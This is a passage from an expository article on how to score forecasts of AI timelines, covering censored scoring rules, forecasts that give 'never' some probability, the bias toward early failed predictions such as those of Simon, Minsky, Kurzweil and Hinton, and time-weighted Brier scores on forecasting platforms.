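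Conditioning on survival also leaves most of the difference in information in place. It gives the 2016 forecaster only the fact that the event did not happen in the following seven years. If the risk is constant, the median wait is still 40 years, so the median moves from 2056 to 2063. Conditioning on survival can never make a median earlier, whereas a real forecaster who had watched seven years of AI research might well have shortened their timeline. The split removes the handicap of having had more years to forecast, but if the 2023 forecaster scored better, the reason could still be better evidence rather than better judgement.

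### Forecasts that give only a few dates

The worked example needs a complete curve, but a typical survey gives only three points. The earliest point for HLMI in the 2016 survey was a 10 per cent chance by about 2031. The probability by 2026 could therefore be anything from zero to 10 per cent, and the censored log score anything from 0 to −0.105. The conditional score for 2023 to 2026 has the same range. The invented 2023 forecaster's score of −0.087 falls within that range, so we can't tell from the three points which forecast is ahead.

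They do show that constant risk describes the respondents' answers poorly. A constant-risk curve with a 40-year median reaches 10 per cent in 2022, nine years before the survey's 10 per cent date, and its raw score of −0.173 is worse than any curve through the three points could receive. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, explains that censored scores generally suffer from the unknown probability between stated points, and that more points reduce the problem. A judge who fills in the gaps should try several plausible curves and check whether the ranking changes.

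The alternative is to score the stated dates directly with the pinball loss. If a forecaster gives date x for probability α and the event happens at t, the loss is:

- α × (t − x), if the event comes after x
- (1 − α) × (x − t), if it comes on or before x

A lower loss is better, and the loss for a median is half its error in years. Taggart and colleagues prove that the method still works under censoring if the judge replaces every forecast or outcome date after the scoring date with the scoring date. If the event has not happened when the judge scores the forecasts in 2026, a median of 2020 has a loss of 0.5 × 6 = 3 years, and a 10 per cent date of 2022 has a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 years.

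A stated date after 2026 receives no penalty, so medians of 2047 and 2056 both score zero, as do all three of the 2016 survey's dates. This scoring avoids guessing the shape of a forecaster's probability curve, but it cannot yet distinguish between forecasters who all expected a long wait. To condition the stated dates on the event not having happened by 2023, a judge would still have to estimate how much probability the forecaster had placed before then.

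To get more from unresolved cases, an older version of the pinball loss splits each one between the scoring date and a point in the far future, with a weight that depends on the true chance of the event by the scoring date. Yanagisawa proves that this version is proper if the weight is correct, but nobody knows the true chance, so some researchers take it from the forecast they are evaluating. Jonkers and colleagues tested this shortcut in four simulated settings. The pinball loss still ranked the true forecast first in all four, but a log score with weights of this kind ranked a false forecast above the true one in three.

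Mean dates are even harder to score. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score based on censored outcomes can generally give forecasters a reason to report their true mean. Two people can assign the same probability to every date up to 2026 and still have means decades apart, because they disagree about the distant future.

### Probability on "never"

The censored log score needs no special rule for forecasters who think the event may never happen, because S(c) already includes the probability of "never". Suppose another forecaster in 2023 gives "never" 20 per cent and spreads the other 80 per cent the same way as the forecaster with the 24-year median. Their survival probability for 2026 is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.917 = 0.934, which scores −0.069 instead of −0.087. If the event came in 2030, they would score −3.97 instead of −3.75.

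No scoring date can confirm a forecast of "never", because the event could still happen later and prove it wrong. In 2026, a forecaster who says "never" gets the same score as one who is certain of 2090. Jonkers and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors who follow patients for two years can estimate five-year risk only by extrapolating.

The probability of "never" also rises as time passes without the event. To condition a forecast on the event not having happened by a later date, a judge must divide the probability of "never" by S, along with the probabilities of all the remaining dates. In the example, the probability of "never" would rise from 20 to 51 per cent after 50 years, even if the forecaster had learned nothing else.

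A common mistake is to score a conditional date as if it were unconditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The probability of no AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 1 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60, but treating 2050 as an ordinary median would lower it to 0.50. If 2050 came without AGI, the mistake would change the log score from −0.51 to −0.69.

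If a forecaster gives some probability to "never", a judge using the CRPS has to set an end date in advance and keep it even if the event happens first. The forecast curve levels off below 100 per cent, so without an end date the squared errors for dates after the event would add up to infinity. For the pinball loss, the judge treats "never" as later than every date and replaces it with the scoring date. This works even for a forecaster who gives "never" more than 50 per cent and so has no median date.

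Zobolas and colleagues identify one case in which a forecast that gives "never" too little probability can get a better censored log score than the true forecast. This can occur when the event may never happen and observation may never end. A fixed scoring date prevents it, because every forecast still unresolved on that day receives ln S(c).

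## Why the predictions that come due first mislead

Many of the best-known predictions about AI give a single date. Until the event happens, such a prediction can prove too early but not too late. Someone who predicted human-level AI for 2020 was clearly wrong by 2021. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, someone who predicted it for 2060 will have been off by more, but nobody can know that before 2035.

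Suppose that in 2005, sixty people each predict a different year for the same event, covering every year from 2006 to 2065, and the event comes in 2035. The group has almost no bias, because 29 predictions are too early, 30 are too late and one is right. But a reviewer who counts failures before 2035 sees only the predictions that were too early, because the later ones haven't come due.

| Date of the count | Known to be too early | Known to be too late | Still open |
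|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Start of 2026 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Start of 2035 | 29 | 0 | 31 |
| End of 2035 | 29 | 30 | 0 |

At the start of 2026, all 20 failures are predictions that were too early, while the 30 that are too late have not yet failed. The failures show only that the event did not happen before 2026. The same 20 predictions would have failed by then if the event were coming in 2027, which would make 38 of the 60 too late. The reviewer could therefore mistake the failures for evidence that people are habitually too optimistic about this event. Censored scores also favour late forecasts until the event happens.

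Predictions about the Millennium Prize Problems followed this pattern. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve one in 2025. jessicata, who reviews AI predictions each year on the web forum LessWrong, marked this false. Todd cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054, and nothing had contradicted that forecast yet. Todd then reports a solution by AI in September 2026. By that measure, McLau's date was less than a year too early for AI in general, and the survey's median was decades too late.

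### Famous predictions in their original wording

Lists of failed predictions often quote them without context. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their sources. The most quoted is from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* dates this prediction to 1965, which moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985.

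In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep it even if machines could do every job. Simon's claim about technical capability was wrong on either reading, but it was not a forecast that machines would do everything better and more cheaply.

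An earlier prediction by Simon is easier to judge. In 1957 he said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 30 years after his deadline.

Marvin Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated the abilities of a robot that could barely manage straight corridors. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s, but its timeline was several times as long as the one in *Life*.

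The inventor Ray Kurzweil's central prediction is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. That prediction is still open, but critics can already examine the ones he made for 2019. Volunteers judged 52 per cent of these false, 15 per cent weakly false, 12 per cent weakly true and 12 per cent true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality.

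Vague wording makes such percentages uncertain. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, points out that misunderstandings of his predictions tend to count against him, because most random statements about the future are false. A true-or-false verdict also hides predictions that were too slow. If Kurzweil said a technology would be common in 2019 and it was already common in 2009, the prediction counts as true.

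In 2016 the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. A fuller quotation in The New Republic adds "It might be 10 years". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website, omits this hedge, sets the deadline at 2021 and calls the prediction wrong because the number of US radiologists has grown. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that growth at about 10 per cent in ten years. Radiologists were still in demand when the ten years ran out in November 2026, as Jones (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

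Employment figures count strongly against Hinton's advice but are only weak evidence about his prediction. Gans, who was in the audience, separates the advice from the prediction. The prediction concerned diagnosis from images, which takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hospitals could therefore need more radiologists even if software read images better than radiologists do.

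Gans reports that almost a decade after the speech, most radiology software could detect only one condition in one type of image, which is more direct evidence that the five-year date was wrong. According to The Decoder, Hinton now says he was too quick and focused too narrowly on image analysis. Settling the ten-year version of the prediction would require comparing software with radiologists across the full range of images in late 2026.

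### Deadlines that passed in 2025

jessicata's latest review gives verdicts on 11 predictions about 2025, which their authors made between 2023 and 2025. It rates nine of them false, mostly false or likely false, one partially correct and one correct. Eight of the nine overestimated how fast AI or its effects would advance. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. Another forecaster expected a score of 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best was 37.2 per cent.

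Whether a prediction came true sometimes depends on what is measured. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. jessicata rates this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects counting lines of code as the measure, because a simple script can generate any number of them. Commenters replied that Amodei might have meant lines, and disagreed over whether to look at Anthropic's own code or at code across the industry.

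The ninth failed prediction was too low. In 2023 Jessica Taylor thought that AI might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later judged that she had underestimated the progress of language models. She could make this error because she was predicting what AI would not do by a certain date. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the one correct prediction, which was also about what AI would not do. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the AI tasks on a list by the end of 2025.

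Errors of this kind also become visible once a capability arrives. For instance, respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

jessicata warns that the sample is one of convenience and favours specific, near-term predictions. People who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect impressive progress, so the eight overestimates say little about what most AI researchers believed.

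### What larger collections found

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had found by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each date to a single year.

Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones.

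Shorter predictions come due sooner, which undermines the comparison with failed predictions, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people made equal numbers of predictions 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, and that AI had not arrived by the end of 2010. All the 10-year predictions would have failed, but only two-thirds of the 20-year ones and one-third of the 30-year ones. The average horizon would be 16.7 years for the failed predictions but 20 for all of them. If failed predictions instead have similar horizons to the whole collection, newer predictions must include more short ones than older predictions did.

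The comparison of experts with non-experts has a simpler flaw. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison apparently used the wrong spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then redid the analysis with AI Impacts' categories. The share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead was 54 per cent among researchers working specifically on AGI, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people outside AI and futurism. The samples are small, but these results don't support the claim that the groups are indistinguishable.

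AI Impacts also edited the collection, removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the 65 that remained. The predicted wait for AI was similar in predictions made before and after 2000. All six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times.

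A 1972 survey suggests that early optimism was less widespread than the six early statements make it seem. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent of the computer scientists surveyed expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected it to take more than 50. A reviewer in 1992 could have shown only the first group to be wrong. The survey covered about ten times as many people as the six statements, and it included people who would never have published a prediction.

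Sceptics are also less likely to name a date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. A collection of dated predictions leaves out remarks like this. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of 1990s futurists and the subjects of one interview series.

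AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes how people who collect predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the original dataset recorded only Kurzweil's prediction. Writers can produce the same effect. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, while the others may leave it out. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimates that such biases make the median public prediction less than a decade earlier.

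Lists that include only failures are even less informative. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people, but readers can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many other predictions came true or remain open. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this problem by marking a list he fixed in advance. He published predictions with dates up to 2050 on 1 January 2018 and began marking them annually a year later (Brooks 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). But he marks them himself, so outside judges would still be useful.

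### Reading a probability into "within 20 years"

To score a statement like Simon's, a judge has to decide how sure the speaker was. If 20 years pass without the event, the score can vary widely depending on that decision.

| Probability read into "within 20 years" | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 75% | 0.56 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
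| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The 50 per cent figure comes from taking the 20-year mark as the speaker's median. Armstrong and Sotala's method could instead treat "within 20 years" as a range and take its midpoint, ten years, as the median. If the yearly risk is constant, a ten-year median implies a 75 per cent chance within 20 years. The higher figures come from reading the statement as a confident promise.

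The choice of reading can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose someone else in 1960 had given an explicit 60 per cent chance of the same event by 1980, a forecast that scores 0.36. Simon scores better than that person on the 50 per cent reading and worse on all the others.

The choice matters even more when scoring a whole curve. By 2026, 66 years had passed since Simon's statement. With a constant yearly risk, reading the statement as a 20-year median gives a censored log score of −2.3, while reading it as a 90 per cent chance within 20 years gives −7.6.

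Conditions attached to a prediction also change its score. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within 100 years. He thought it more likely than not that it would come within that time. If 20 years was his median given arrival within the century, his overall probability of arrival by 1979 could have been as low as 25 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.06. A judge who ignored the condition would score him at 0.25. In 1965 Good said only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more probable than not in the twentieth century, so his score for that statement could be from 0.25 to 1.

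AI Impacts tries to read less into each statement. It records the earliest date by which a person's words imply that AI is more likely than not, and the latest date by which they imply that it is less likely than not. In the edited collection, the median was 2037 for the earliest dates and 2033 for the latest dates, compared with 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's method. A drawback of AI Impacts' approach is that it records 3000 for someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, even if that person expects it much sooner.

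The year named in a forecast may not be the forecaster's median. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the time the scenario AI 2027 came out, its title year was more of an early illustration than co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median. Even when a year is a median, it may be unclear which part of the year is meant. When Eli Lifland compiled Kokotajlo's past forecasts, he assumed that a bare year meant halfway through it. That assumption could be off by up to six months, which hardly matters for a forecast of 2070 but can determine whether a prediction about next year counts as correct.

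The best remedy is for forecasters to state their confidence. When Brundage reviewed his own AI forecasts from 2016, he noted that calculating a Brier score would require him to assign probabilities after the fact, because he had never stated his confidence. He suggested that other people might do this with less bias. He gave probabilities for 2017, such as an 80 per cent chance that the best median score across a set of Atari games would fall between 300 and 500 per cent.

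A judge can report an older statement's score under several readings, but it helps to agree on what a recent statement means before its deadline. For example, Redwood Research proposed a testable definition for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance under that definition.

### Whether failed deadlines show overconfidence

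The asymmetry does not excuse confident predictions that fail. If someone was 90 per cent sure of an event by 2020 and it didn't happen, their Brier score on that question is 0.81, whatever happens later. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from five case studies that experts are generally overconfident.

Disagreement among forecasters can reveal overconfidence before the event happens. Suppose that each of the 60 people in the opening example was 90 per cent sure of being within five years of the right date. Whenever the event came, at most 11 of them, or 18 per cent, could be right. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of 50 years between expert predictions were common, which means that many of those experts must be wrong by decades. How overconfident they were depends on how sure they were of their predictions.

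For short deadlines, the best evidence comes from predictions about many different events. Twenty failed dates for the same event all reflect the single fact that it has not happened yet. jessicata's 11 predictions cover a range of events, and only two were even partially correct. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of coming true, two or fewer would come true about 3 per cent of the time. The events were not fully independent, and jessicata did not choose them at random. Still, the result suggests that people who publish bold predictions about the next year or two are too confident, even if they mean only "probably" when they write "will".

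That is a reason to discount similar predictions with short deadlines, but not to assume that the event is far away. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor then warns against a higher dose. If the doctor thinks each increase has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of four safe increases in a row is 41 per cent, so that outcome is unsurprising and does not show that the fifth will be safe.

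## Weighting errors by when the forecast was held

Most methods for evaluating probability forecasts assume one forecast per event, as Regnier (2018) points out in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*. But forecasters often change their minds, as Metaculus users have about general AI, and anyone scoring them has to decide how much weight to give each version. One option is to score the forecast on every day it stood and take the average. Another is to weight some days more than others, to allow for the better information forecasters have later.

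### Four ways to average a changing forecast

Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for T days, and each forecast stands until the forecaster changes it. Let eₜ be the Brier score of the forecast standing on day t. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, compare four averages of these daily scores. On the 0-to-1 scale, they are:

- Plain average Brier score: Σ eₜ / n, over the n days on which the forecaster had a forecast
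- Mean daily Brier score: Σ eₜ / T, where a missing day gets the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day
- Ignorance-prior Brier score: Σ eₜ / T, where a missing day gets 0.25, the score of a 50 per cent forecast
- Time-weighted Brier score: Σ wₜeₜ / Σ wₜ, where a missing day gets 0.25 and the weights wₜ rise towards resolution

Forecasters can improve their plain average score by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. The mean daily score reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because a forecaster who has not yet answered gets the group's score, and the group usually improves as news arrives. If missing days are scored as 0.25 instead, forecasters benefit from answering as soon as they know enough to beat a coin toss.

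When events are rare, scores that include that penalty may reflect participation more than foresight. Someone who knows only that such events happen 5 per cent of the time can expect a score of 0.0475 by forecasting 5 per cent, compared with 0.25 for giving no forecast.

Schuler and colleagues recommend linear weights, wₜ = t, so that the hundredth day counts 100 times as much as the first. They also test square-root, S-shaped and exponential weights. The exponential weights, wₜ = eᵗ (e ≈ 2.718), put about 63 per cent of the total on the last day, even if the question has been open for years. If the judge counts time in years, the same share falls on the last year. Linear weights depend much less on the unit of time.

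### A ten-year example

Suppose a question runs for ten years and resolves yes. One forecaster gives the truth a probability of 0.2 for five years and then 0.8. Another does the reverse. A third says nothing for five years and then says 0.8. With linear weights of 1 to 10, the first five years have a combined weight of 15 and the last five have 40. The score of the forecaster who was wrong and then right is

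(15 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04) / 55 = 0.204

For the mean daily score, the table fills the third person's silent years with the average of the other two.

| Forecaster | Plain average | Mean daily | Ignorance-prior | Time-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.204 |
| 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.476 |
| Silent, then 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.145 | 0.097 |

The forecaster who started late has the best score in every column, because giving a probability of 0.2 to something that happens adds a penalty of 0.64 a year, while making no forecast adds at most 0.34. But forecasting early would have improved the score of anyone who leaned even slightly the right way. For example, someone who gave 0.6 for five years and then 0.8 would have a time-weighted score of 0.073.

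The two people who gave forecasts throughout the period have equal scores when their errors are unweighted. They score 0.264 and 0.416 with square-root weights, but 0.044 and 0.636 with exponential weights that measure time in years. A judge who picked the weights after seeing the forecasts could make the gap almost as large or small as they liked.

### What the weights change in practice

Schuler and colleagues tested the scores in simulated tournaments where they knew each forecaster's true foresight. In each tournament, 200 forecasters spent 90 days answering ten questions that became easier over time. They ran 16 variants 1,000 times each. The three kinds of score that count missing days tracked true foresight better than the plain average did. The differences among those three were small on average, but most of the rising weights gave steadier results from one run to the next.

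This result comes partly from the design of the simulation. Schuler and colleagues assumed that people with more foresight also tend to start earlier and update more often. When they removed these links, the linear weights no longer had any advantage, even over the plain average. The weighted score had been using promptness as a sign of skill, and the simulation can't show that the two are linked because it assumed they were.

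Their real data come from the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, with 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. To measure how closely the scores agreed about who was better, they used a regression slope that is 1 when a gap between forecasters on one score goes with an equal gap on another. The slopes were only 0.63 to 0.69 between the plain average and the other scores, but 0.94 to 1.00 among the other scores. The slope between the ignorance-prior score and the linear time-weighted score was 0.99, not significantly different from 1. Counting missing days therefore changed forecasters' relative standing noticeably, and giving late days more weight as well hardly changed it further.

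Schuler and colleagues still prefer linear weights, partly because these favoured superforecasters the most. The coefficient for being in a superforecaster team was −0.85 on the linear score, −0.78 on the ignorance-prior score and −0.56 on the plain average, where lower scores are better. Counting missing days therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the difference between the plain and linear coefficients. This is weak support for the weights, because the tournament's organisers had chosen superforecasters for their past accuracy, and people who update regularly gain from any score that penalises missing or stale forecasts.

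Taking a half-hour online course in probability and belonging to an ordinary team were each associated with slightly better plain averages, but neither was significantly associated with the new scores. Schuler and colleagues suggest that courses and meetings delay people's forecasts because they take time. If so, the training could still have improved the forecasts people did make. For comparing AI forecasts, the plain average is more relevant unless everyone had reason to answer on the first day.

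### Whether early or late accuracy should count for more

The argument for weighting later errors more heavily is that someone who is still wrong when evidence is plentiful has arguably shown worse judgement than someone who was wrong when evidence was scarce.

Early accuracy may be more useful than late accuracy to people who have to act on forecasts. A government that needs five years to prepare gains little from a forecast that becomes accurate a year before the event. Anand (2022), in *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter?*, found that US winter weather advisories with longer lead times reduced vehicle crashes, even when they were less accurate than later advisories. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and made earlier than other good forecasts.

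The forecasting website Metaculus used to give a 50 per cent bonus for a forecaster's last prediction on some questions. It ended the bonus for questions closing after April 2022, partly to encourage accuracy over a question's whole lifetime. In a later discussion of its scoring, Metaculus proposed ranking people by the forecast they held when only 10 per cent of a question's lifetime had passed.

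Schuler and colleagues reply that if someone is right early and wrong late, the early success was probably luck. They argue that people with real foresight would have kept a correct forecast, and that lucky early forecasts will be followed by unlucky ones on other questions. They add that decision makers often revise good decisions in response to later, worse forecasts.

A simple calculation supports part of this reply. When a well-calibrated forecaster moves from 0.2 to 0.8 or back, the new forecast is on the right side of 0.5 four times out of five, so their record will contain about four wrong-then-right changes for every right-then-wrong one. Someone who chose between 0.2 and 0.8 by tossing a coin would produce about equal numbers of both. A right-then-wrong change is therefore some evidence of poor judgement, although misleading news will sometimes lead a good forecaster to make one.

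But luck is mainly a problem of small samples, which weighting does not solve. Suppose someone's early forecasts lean the right way on 16 of 20 unrelated questions, when guessing would get half of them right. The chance of doing at least this well by luck is about 0.6 per cent, yet linear weights discount these forecasts as heavily as they would a single lucky guess. In the ten-year example, someone who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.8 in the first five years, instead of guessing between 0.2 and 0.8, would improve their average score by 0.15 with equal weights but by only 0.08 with linear ones.

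A judge can avoid choosing whether early or late errors should count more by reporting early and late scores separately. If the aim is to compare judgement, measuring the question's difficulty at each date is also better than assuming that it became easier at a constant rate.

### Questions that end early

Metaculus averages scores over the whole period a question is due to stay open. In its example, a question runs for five days and resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40 per cent on the second, 70 per cent on the third and fourth, and 80 per cent on the fifth. Their Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. The day without a forecast scores the same as a forecast of 50 per cent, as it does under the ignorance-prior score. Metaculus also calculates coverage, the share of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had an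 active prediction, which is 80 per cent in this example.

If the event happens before the scheduled close, everyone scores 0 for the remaining days, and those days still count in the average. A forecaster who correctly expected an early event can therefore get a small score.

The rule prevents a serious distortion, which Sempere and Lawsen (2021) describe in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and several similar platforms averaged scores only up to the day a question resolved. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that an event will happen after two weeks, and is sure that otherwise the question will run for a year and resolve no. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it does not, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. The expected penalty for an initial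 forecast of p is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected error is lowest when p is 0.74, so a person who believes the probability is 10 per cent does best by saying 74 per cent. Dividing by 52 weeks in both cases makes 10 per cent the best answer again. The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the flaw during the intelligence tournament, but that other participants voted against correcting it. The forecasters whom Schuler and colleagues studied may therefore have had a reason to exaggerate the chance of early events.

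More generally, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and the judge gives their error k times as much weight if the event happens as if it does not. Under the Brier score, their best report is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

For any p between 0 and 1, this equals p only if k is 1. The weight can depend on when a person makes the forecast, and *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) uses this in its scoring scheme. But if the weight depends on what happens, a proper score generally stops being proper, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026) explain in *Time preference effects in forecasting*.

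### Why AI timelines break the weights

Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so nobody can set weights in advance that rise linearly until then. A judge could set them after it arrives, but each forecast's weight would then depend on the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that AI will reach some capability after one year, and otherwise expects it not to do so during the ten years the question runs. The first year's forecast determines the whole score if the capability arrives, but under linear weights it counts for only 1/55 of the score if it does not. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 86 per cent in the first year, compared with 53 per cent if all years count equally. Linear weights strengthen the incentive to exaggerate because the first year counts for so little when the question runs its full length. Schuler and colleagues offer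 a proof that their score is strictly proper, but this can hold only if the weights do not depend on when the event happens.

The starting date is just as arbitrary. If the judge numbers the years from 2016, linear weights make a forecast held in 2026 count 11 times as much as one held in 2016. If the numbering starts in 1960, when Herbert Simon made his 20-year prediction, the 2026 forecast counts 1.18 times as much.

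Even fixed weights may not ensure honest answers, because people may care more about a score they will receive next year than about one in ten years. In the same example, a forecaster who discounts future rewards by 5 per cent a year would do best by reporting about 15 per cent instead of 10.

Hoga and Lehmann found a pattern consistent with this on Metaculus, which publishes scores soon after each question resolves. They compared 775 questions that had fixed resolution dates with 798 that could resolve early only if the event happened. In their main analysis, they compared each of 202 forecasters' answers on one kind of question with the same person's answers on the other, adjusting for topic. For events that happened 30 per cent of the time, the average forecast was about 33 per cent when the date was fixed and 36 per cent when the question could resolve early. For events that happened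 70 per cent of the time, the figures were about 70 and 79 per cent.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience. Forecasts were too low on questions about whether something would *not* happen, and they consider a cognitive bias an unlikely explanation for that reversal. But people who overestimate how soon things will change would give the same answers. Most of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, so the size of the effect on long-range AI questions is unknown, though Hoga and Lehmann expect it to be larger.

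Expert surveys raise a different problem. Metaculus users know that their forecasts stand until they change them, but respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey answered only once. Suppose a survey respondent gives the true outcome a probability of 0.2 in the first year of the ten-year example and is never asked again. Their time-weighted score is 0.64 if the judge lets the answer stand, and 0.257 if the judge counts it for one year and treats the other nine as missing. A respondent who said 0.8 would score 0.04 under the first method and 0.246 under the second. The first method holds people to views they may have abandoned, while the second gives good and bad answers almost the same score.

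Neither choice gives a fair comparison with someone who kept updating. The respondent who said 0.2 and the person who later moved to 0.8 made the same forecast in the first year, but the second person's time-weighted score is 0.204 because they could respond to nine more years of news. Metaculus acknowledges a milder version of this problem, in which its users may score poorly because they lacked the time to update.

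### Fixed calendar windows

Averaging works better if the judge fixes the dates in advance instead of counting back from the event. Hoga and Lehmann recommend asking whether something will have happened by a stated day, such as 1 January 2031, and withholding rewards until then, so that forecasters aren't rewarded sooner if the event happens early. Asking about several such days can produce a rough probability curve, though with less detail than a full distribution. People may still lack motivation when the dates are distant.

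For example, a judge could ask whether AI will reach a capability by the end of 2030, and score the forecasts people hold in each year from 2026 to 2030. With equal weights, the judge would add up the yearly Brier scores and divide by five. If the capability arrived at the end of 2027, everyone would score zero for the remaining three years and the judge would still divide by five, so the early arrival would give no extra weight to the forecasts people held before it. Weights rising from 1 to 5 would also work if the judge always divided by 15, but equal weights are easier to defend because rising weights made little difference in the tournament data. Someone who answered only in 2026 should be compared with other people's forecasts from 2026 and left out of the later years.

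These scores work best for questions with a scheduled end date. If several people keep updating their forecasts of an AI model's test score on 31 December, the question stays open for the same length of time however well the model performs, and they all have the same chance to respond to news. A person who forecast only in 2016 and one who began in 2026 did not forecast over the same period, so no weighting can separate the difference in their judgement from the effect of the second person's ten extra years of information.

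## Adjusting for what could be known on the issue date

Comparing each forecast with a benchmark from its own issue date can go some way towards separating judgement from information. Suppose one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.21 on a set of questions in 2016, when the benchmark scores 0.25. Another averages 0.12 on a different set in 2026, when the benchmark scores 0.13. Their skill scores are:

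- 2016: 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16
- 2026: 1 − 0.12/0.13 = 0.08

The 2016 forecaster has the worse raw score but improved on their benchmark by twice the percentage that the later forecaster did. This ranking depends on the benchmarks being accurate. If a competent person in 2016 could have scored 0.22, the 2016 forecaster's skill score would drop to 0.05, and the later forecaster would rank higher.

### Skill scores and peer scores

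A skill score can reward dishonesty if a judge calculates it for each question and then takes the average. Suppose the benchmark gives an event a 10 per cent chance and a forecaster believes the chance is 20 per cent. If the event does not happen, the benchmark scores 0.01, so dividing by its score multiplies the forecaster's error by 100. If the event happens, the benchmark scores 0.81 and the multiplier is only 1.2. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.3 per cent. The distortion almost disappears if the judge averages the forecaster's scores and the benchmark's scores over many questions, then divides once.

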